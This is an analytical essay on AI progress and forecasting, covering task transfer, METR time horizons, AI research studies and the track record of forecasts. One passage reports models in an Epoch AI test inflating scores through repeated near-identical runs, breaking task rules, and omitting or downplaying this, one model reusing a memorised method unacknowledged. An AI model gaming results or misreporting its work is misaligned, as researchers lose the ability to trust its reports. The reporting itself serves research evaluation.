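Their reply is persuasive about some obstacles and weak about others. Much of the work of reorganising a firm is office work, such as learning how people work now, rewriting software and training staff. AI that could do any remote job could do most of this too, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Such AI would probably spread quickly through software and finance, where much of the work is already digital. It would do less to shorten a clinical trial, change a licensing law or build a power station. *AI is not normal technology* makes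 a related criticism, that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it may not keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Harm may also spread faster than benefits. Jones points out that damage to one weak link can break the whole chain, so AI that is superhuman only at software could still help someone attack the financial system. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker does not have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI. They want governments to spend more on defences now, even though they expect the economy to change over decades.

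## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

AI systems could become far more capable even if most firms are slow to adopt them. How fast they improve depends partly on whether their gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, carry over to work that is hard to score. People who think the slow phase is over mostly expect the gains to carry over, or think it won't matter if they don't.

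So far the gains are uneven. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and those three mostly cover programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, a setup that companies have not focused on in recent training. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration there could easily go undetected.

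### Why cheap scoring matters

Reinforcement learning works only if some attempts score better than others. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem once in a hundred tries. A batch of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of containing a success, and if all eight fail, training has no successful attempt to reinforce. A batch of a thousand will almost certainly contain a success, and running that many is practical if a program can score each attempt in seconds.

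Choosing a research direction is different, because a choice may take a year to show results and good choices often fail through bad luck. Suppose one way of choosing projects succeeds 20% of the time and a better way succeeds 25% of the time. A standard statistical test would need about 1,100 projects chosen each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no company could run 2,200 year-long projects to make the comparison. Management is also hard to practise, because every decision changes the team.

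Taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, has no agreed score. A company can have experts or another model judge it, but experts are slow and expensive, and a model trained on a judge's ratings may learn to get higher ratings without doing better work.

Reliable checking also helps after training, when a company runs many attempts at one problem and has to pick an answer. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts and ten are right. The table shows what happens if the checker accepts all ten right answers and some wrong ones.

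| Share of wrong answers accepted | Attempts accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 50% |
| 1% | 110 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,009 | 1% |

Spending more on computing is therefore very effective when checking is exact, and much less so when the judge is even slightly unreliable.

### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics shows how far AI can go when its work can be checked exactly. Litt (2026) notes in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI was solving major open questions by itself only a year after its gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts may have tried and failed to solve an open problem for a century, whereas a contest problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours.

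*Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher, describes how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a system of 10,000 agents that used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Brown says models generally do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Dividing the work among agents is less efficient, because no single agent has everything in its context, but it is much quicker.

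Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. Alpöge had worked with Claude, and the announcement was four pages long. The formal proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

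These results show that skill carried over from short problems to long ones, and from problems with known answers to problems without them. But the answers could still be checked exactly, so the results are strong evidence that difficulty alone will not stop AI, but much weaker evidence about how well it will do work that nobody can score.

Toby Ord's caution that proof is only part of mathematics therefore still applies. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives an example from his own research where little of the value may lie in the proof. The theorem he considers his second-best result takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right, and the achievement was getting them right. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, likewise thinks mathematicians should now concentrate on deciding which mathematics is worth doing.

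Ord is right that the famous proofs do not show AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields, but they do not show that it can't. A company that wants to demonstrate progress will choose a famous problem because everyone can recognise success. It may take decades to tell whether a new field is valuable, and AI has been doing serious mathematics for about a year. Litt assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics, and worries that universities will fail to adapt and human understanding will stall.

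### METR's harder tasks

METR's update of 20 November tests both kinds of work. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. If the trend continued, in the autumn of 2028 a model would have even odds of completing a checkable task of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

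The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in its estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. A large systematic error could make horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, but at the present pace that would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimates could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Those tasks would then seem shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing even faster than METR estimates.

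Models did worse on the tasks that needed judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But models are improving at this work too. Newer ones such as Opus 5.5 produce test designs that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while the designs models produced a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is compatible with the first finding if the bar marks competent work and METR needs something better. The METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish. Ratings like these have no unit equivalent to hours, so it is hard to tell whether the next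 step up will take six months or five years.

### Rediscovering a training method

Two other studies tested AI on original AI research, one with a numerical score and one without. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes the first, InnovationEval. In it, two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The target was the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access.

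Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. In the full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

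Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best ones. If results vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than average, even though nothing has improved. The models' own reasoning includes acknowledgments that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out, so a researcher would have to check everything they reported.

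Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of SDPO, but neither fully matched it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 abandoned the method after several failed experiments. Carrying out a research idea is therefore still difficult for AI, as is thinking of one.

The models did badly even though a training method is easy to score, and people who expect checkable research to be automated first have to explain why. But the test does not show how an average researcher would have done. Epoch AI picked a success from the published literature as the target, and many good researchers given the same resources would also fail to invent something as useful as SDPO.

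### Research questions without a score

The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested AI on questions that had no score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was trained to handle. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

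Both rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented processors, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished papers. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the original researchers. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too early and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

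The agents made poor use of criticism, adding caveats to their work instead of starting again. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues think AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. If AI can judge research accurately, companies could use its verdicts as a training score, and open-ended research would become partly checkable.

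Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not inflate their results, and they dropped appealing claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because they had no single score to raise. Scores that are easy to compute help training, but models can also game them.

The study is small, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who hold the gradual view, were also co-authors. However, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Before seeing any results, twelve co-authors gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". If that were the true rate for each paper, two rejections would happen about half the time, so the very low scores are more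 informative than the rejections.

### Behind, or falling further behind?

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and that people mistake its worse performance for slow improvement. In one of his examples, experts and models scored more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have come steadily closer to the experts since 2023 and would equal them in the first half of 2028 if that trend continued. In law, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a demanding benchmark in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

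He also cites a test of research taste, in which models design experiments to improve another model. Models with better taste need less computing power to reach the same result, and scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. This is useful evidence about designing experiments, but the models didn't choose the goal. Tests of this kind always leave out the least checkable work, because a researcher must find a way to score a task before showing progress on it.

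Todd's commercial evidence is weaker. He reports that books with more than a quarter of their text written by AI now bring in about 10% of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. This shows that people buy these books, but not that AI has become good at planning a book.

Records from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems because employees chose the tasks for their own purposes. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers agents' uneven performance in its research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Such programming should be fairly easy to check, so agents probably don't fail only because tasks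 are hard to check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate AI's usefulness. At 80% success, the time horizons he estimated from the same models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work. The ratio for Google was 41. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about eighteen months behind benchmarks, close to Todd's "couple of years". But Naam finds that the horizon for OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, and if that continues, real work will fall further behind.

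Some critics have replied to Naam that employees sometimes ask for the impossible. Even a small share of impossible tasks can make a model's measured horizon much too short. Suppose a model completes half of all feasible ten-hour tasks and 80% of feasible two-hour tasks, and its odds of success keep improving at the same rate as tasks get shorter. If 15% of tasks are impossible, it must complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. It can do that only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the two hours it manages when every task is feasible. This could explain part of the gap. The gap could also grow if employees trust AI with messier work as it improves, but four months of data are too few to show whether that is happening.

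### Does AI research need the uncheckable part?

Nathan Lambert accepts much of the case for rapid progress. He points out that many parts of building AI are easy to score, for example by how many tokens each chip processes per second or how much each answer costs. Companies were already cutting the cost of running a model by 10–30% after announcing its price. He thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of designs and data for current types of models.

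He adds that qualification because he expects automated research to produce cheaper and better models of the same kind. These models might still have no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. He therefore expects fast progress in the areas that matter most to AI companies, but does not expect it to lead to general superintelligence.

Todd replies that finding better learning algorithms may itself be a checkable task, because researchers can measure how efficiently an algorithm learns. A more efficient algorithm would let AI learn hard-to-score work from fewer examples. He thinks AI might find one in as little as a year. Patel's comparison between AI research and mathematics relies on the same idea.

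More efficient learning would help only if the AI learned more from each project than whether it succeeded. No algorithm can reliably tell a 20% success rate from a 25% one using only the outcomes of ten projects. People can learn from so few because they also work out why a project failed. An AI that could do this well would need far fewer than the 1,100 projects in the earlier example. Companies could test for this ability with short projects, but an AI that can explain why an afternoon's experiment failed might not be able to explain why a two-year programme did.

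AI does not need this ability to speed up research. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. If choosing and judging take a tenth of researchers' time, the weak-link formula gives a tenfold gain from automating the rest, provided there are enough chips. A much larger gain would require AI to take over the judging too. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

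### What would settle it

The most direct test would be a larger version of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which graders saw human and AI papers without knowing which was which. Even nine questions would be informative, because if AI had a 30% chance of acceptance on each, it would be rejected on all nine only about 4% of the time. Model use would cost $27,000, at $3,000 per question, plus the cost of the experts' time and the processors. The graders should compare papers directly instead of relying on ordinary peer review, because when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

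To test Todd's reply, a company would have to let AI search for a better learning method using only checkable tasks, train a model with that method, and give it the nine questions. If the new model's papers did as well as the human ones, and papers by a similar model trained the old way did not, research on checkable tasks would have produced skill at work that can't be checked. If AI kept finding methods that made training cheaper but its papers did not improve, Lambert's forecast would look right. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with more papers and newer models, and Owen and Bye plan to expand theirs.

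## Whose forecasts have held up

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, but the target dates of many shorter-term forecasts have passed. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities and AI companies' revenue. Company leaders have often delivered later than they promised, and predicted changes in politics and culture have often come late too. People who expected little from AI in the near term were wrong about what it would be able to do by now, but so far they have been right that it would have little effect on the wider economy.

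### The first forecasts came too early

Early AI forecasters made the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such predictions to their original sources. In 1962 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

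Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate this optimism. Simon's best-known line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, such as those involving rough terrain or dealing with others face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage there. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

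Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty. No such computer existed by 2022, so the 42% were right.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s onwards. The most common prediction was that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked like other people's, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet. The column they took for a list of experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions, 54%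 of those from people working specifically on AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

A forecaster can keep predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away without being inconsistent. Someone who gives it a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always have a median forecast of twenty years. But that person would also have given only a one-in-eight chance of sixty years passing without it, so the long wait is some evidence that the early forecasts were too optimistic.

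By 2016, researchers were predicting some advances too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates from a survey that year with what happened. Researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected it to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans soon afterwards, but neither had happened by the time of the comparison.

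### The 2022 tournament

The XPT is a better test because its forecasters gave probabilities for precisely defined events. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's test results, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

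| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035. Both forecasts were much too late, although the experts' was closer. The four failures are closer to one large error than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of language models in 2022 would have missed all four.

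The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the actual amount. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Assuming no change worked well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. For AI, extending the trend was more accurate than assuming no change.

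### Eighteen months of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. When he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks his forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still expected too little.

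| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most of the LEAP panel) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
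| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, when he joined LEAP, and he was more optimistic than most of its members. He expected a score of 97% in 2030, and AI nearly reached that more than three years early. He did better on the length of software tasks AI can complete, predicting six hours by the end of 2026, which looks about right.

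Programming scores also rose faster than LEAP's experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 their median forecast for a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen. The experts had expected about two in 2026. They were too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is too small to show reliably by how much.

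People who followed AI closely forecast some of these scores well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, made forecasts for the end of that year. Epoch AI found that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. That forecast was higher than the one Todd made months later for the end of 2026. Their forecasts were too low for tests of computer use (60%, against an actual 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62%, against 82%), and too high for a programming test (88%, against 80.9%). The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

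Even they underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the true figure of about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold from the true figure, and Epoch AI calculates that if they had started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

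The superforecasters' figure of $90 billion for 2026 was slightly too low by July, when the actual figure was $100 billion. If that keeps tripling every year, it will be about $160 billion by December, and their forecast will be far too low. Todd's may be too high, since his median for the leading companies was $225 billion.

### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

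A median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of success by September 2026 if the chance were the same every year. LEAP's experts were less pessimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports their median forecast as a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Their median for 2027 was 10%, although a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

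Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, who had no reason to flatter AI companies, accept that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. In a declaration released about a week after the Navier–Stokes solution, they also argue that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026) reports on the declaration in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, and Tao (2026) reproduces it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

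### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, was one of the most accurate forecasts of this period and also among the most aggressive. It describes AI automating programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this to 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70–90%. Within that range, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after publication.

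The average covers very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on a programming benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version. The average therefore depends a good deal on which predictions they count and how they combine them.

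The scenario described what its writers thought was the most likely course of events, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. Lifland's median for AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both men's medians about a year and a half earlier for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

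Their political predictions did worse. They expected that by mid-2026 China would be merging its AI projects, American companies would be protecting themselves much better against theft, and the public would be paying far more attention to AI. The first two had not happened, and public concern, as measured by a survey, had hardly changed. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, but he wrongly expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs.

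Other groups have made similar errors. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. In an earlier analysis of forecasts on the site Metaculus, Open Philanthropy found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

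### Promises that came late

AI company leaders were usually too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent claims, five of which have reached their deadlines. Only one of those five was correct. Dario Amodei wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct claim came from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

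The fourth failure was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. This suggests his advice was bad, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about the software's ability, because hospitals can need more radiologists even when software reads scans well. The list of failures also focuses on the most prominent public claims, which are probably more extreme than most of what company leaders believe.

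Todd judges them less harshly, and thinks that anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. But for any promise about AGI, it matters a great deal whether the delay is fixed or grows with the time promised. If everything takes three times as long as promised, a six-month promise is met a year late and a three-year promise six years late. Musk made his claim in late 2024, so allowing him three times as long would give him until the end of 2027.

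Some of the boldest forecasts cannot be judged yet. In early 2025, Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic has officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

Forecasts that the economy would change little have held up so far. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now. This is only weak evidence for pessimism about AI's near-term effects, because nearly everyone made the same forecast. People also used AI for more of their work, and paid more for it, than forecasters expected.

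### Why the forecasts were too low

One of the two main reasons Todd gives for his own errors is that, in early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to its old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. Suppose a quantity used to double every year and has recently begun to double every four months. In two years it will grow fourfold at the old rate and 64-fold at the new one. A forecast of 16-fold growth, which is halfway between them in doublings, will be four times too low if the new rate continues.

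That may still have been a reasonable forecast at the time. If the two rates were equally likely, a middle prediction would have limited the error either way, and the mistake would have been to give it too narrow a range. A middle prediction becomes unreasonable once the faster rate has lasted for a year or more. Yet in spring 2026 LEAP's panel still seemed to be using something like an old trend. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when that survey opened. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months. At METR's latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach about 7.5 hours by then.

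Todd also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the number of problems that AI can solve, even though it looks tiny. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the same step would take a score from 10% to 20%, whereas someone counting percentage points would expect only 12%. Doubling cannot continue past 100%, so odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved) work better for scores near the top.

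The table extrapolates 2025's progress on FrontierMath by nine months, to September 2026, when the actual score was 94%. It uses two starting points because the best score was 2% until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%, around the time people were making their forecasts for 2025.

| Starting score for 2025 | Same gain in percentage points | Same growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% |

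The forecast that uses odds and the lower starting point comes close to the right answer. With the higher starting point, the forecasts on both scales are about 40 points too low. Misreading the scores therefore explains only part of the error. Either progress sped up in 2026, which Todd thinks he should have allowed for, or o3's early score was not comparable with later ones.

He also expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Several of the 421 forecasters made a simpler mistake on the cybersecurity test. They explained their low forecasts by saying that its tasks were very hard, without working out how quickly scores had been rising.

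By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected his two main errors, and his forecasts were more accurate after that. Others can copy the correction, but someone who has underestimated the pace of change several times may start to predict faster change in every forecast, including those about politics or daily life, where people have usually expected too much.

### Does the record fit Amara's law?

Amara's law predicts that technology will disappoint in the short run, as it did when measured against Musk's date for superhuman AI and the XPT's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture. But forecasts of AI's abilities since 2022 proved too low within three or four years, and sometimes within months.

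The first generation of AI researchers also doesn't fit the second half of the law, that people underestimate the long run. Their forecasts were too optimistic at ten, twenty and thirty years. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, it will be 52 years later than the date Good gave in 1962, so the law would hold only if half a century counted as the short run.

AI's effects are still small, but most forecasters expected that. So even if the law is about a technology's effects, they did not overestimate the short run. The slow-then-fast view has to rest on reasons specific to AI, such as its inability to learn on the job or the tasks that resist automation.

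### From eighteen months to 2050

An accurate forecast for 2026 is weak evidence that the forecaster is right about the long term. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

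Eighteen months is also only a sixteenth of the time left until 2050. The recent record should change near-term forecasts much more than long-term ones, because people who disagreed about 2026 often expected much the same by 2050. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2050 on a fast view, but chances of 5% and 70% on a slow-then-fast view. Someone who gives the two views equal weight will put the overall chance at about 33% by 2030 and 80% by 2050. If recent events were four times as likely on the fast view, that person should raise its weight to 80%. Their forecast then rises from 33% to 49% for 2030, but only from 80% to 86% for 2050.

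Older long-range forecasts offer little help. Cold Takes, a blog on long-term questions, reports that repeated searches for the track record of past futurists have mostly found it hard to judge. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that predictions of human-level AI are spread over about a century, so many must be wrong, although the spread could still be informative. LEAP's panel, which has repeatedly underestimated how fast test scores would rise, gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Those underestimates are a reason to suspect that the date is too late, but LEAP's definition of AGI also covers a great deal of work that the tests do not measure.

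Nardo gives another reason for caution. The best forecasters of AI succeeded largely by extending trends in what models could do, even when the results sounded like science fiction. From now on, the pace of progress may depend more on whether governments restrict AI, whether the United States and China negotiate, and whether a conflict over Taiwan stops the supply of chips. Those questions can't be answered by extending trends, and the same forecasters have a poor record on questions of this kind.

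Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy declines on less familiar kinds of question. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, including whether AGI exists by then. The results will be the first good evidence on whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight.

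## How an assumption about pace changes the forecast date

Extending a trend has worked well for AI forecasters, but they still have to choose which trend to extend. Two people can agree about what AI can do today and what a milestone requires, but give dates years apart because they assume different rates of progress.

### From 27 hours to a working year

Time horizons give the simplest case. If the horizon is now *h* hours, the target is *H* hours and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait in months is

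*d* × log₂(*H* / *h*)

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours. Reaching a working month (167 hours) would take 2.6 more doublings, and reaching a working year (2,000 hours) would take 6.2. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it does now, models would reach a working month in about 9 months and a working year in about 22. If each doubling took seven months instead, they would reach them in about 18 and 43 months.

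In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months for models released since 2019. It noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a later update confirmed the faster rate, which multiplies horizons by about ten a year instead of 3.3. But METR (2026) found that the updated trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the update's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

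An error in the starting horizon moves every forecast date by the same number of months, but an error in the doubling time moves distant dates more. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months delays a horizon of one working month by nine months and a horizon of one working year by 21. By September 2027, the horizon would be about 167 hours at the faster rate and 69 at the slower one. METR could easily tell these apart if it can make tasks that long.

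### What the date leaves out

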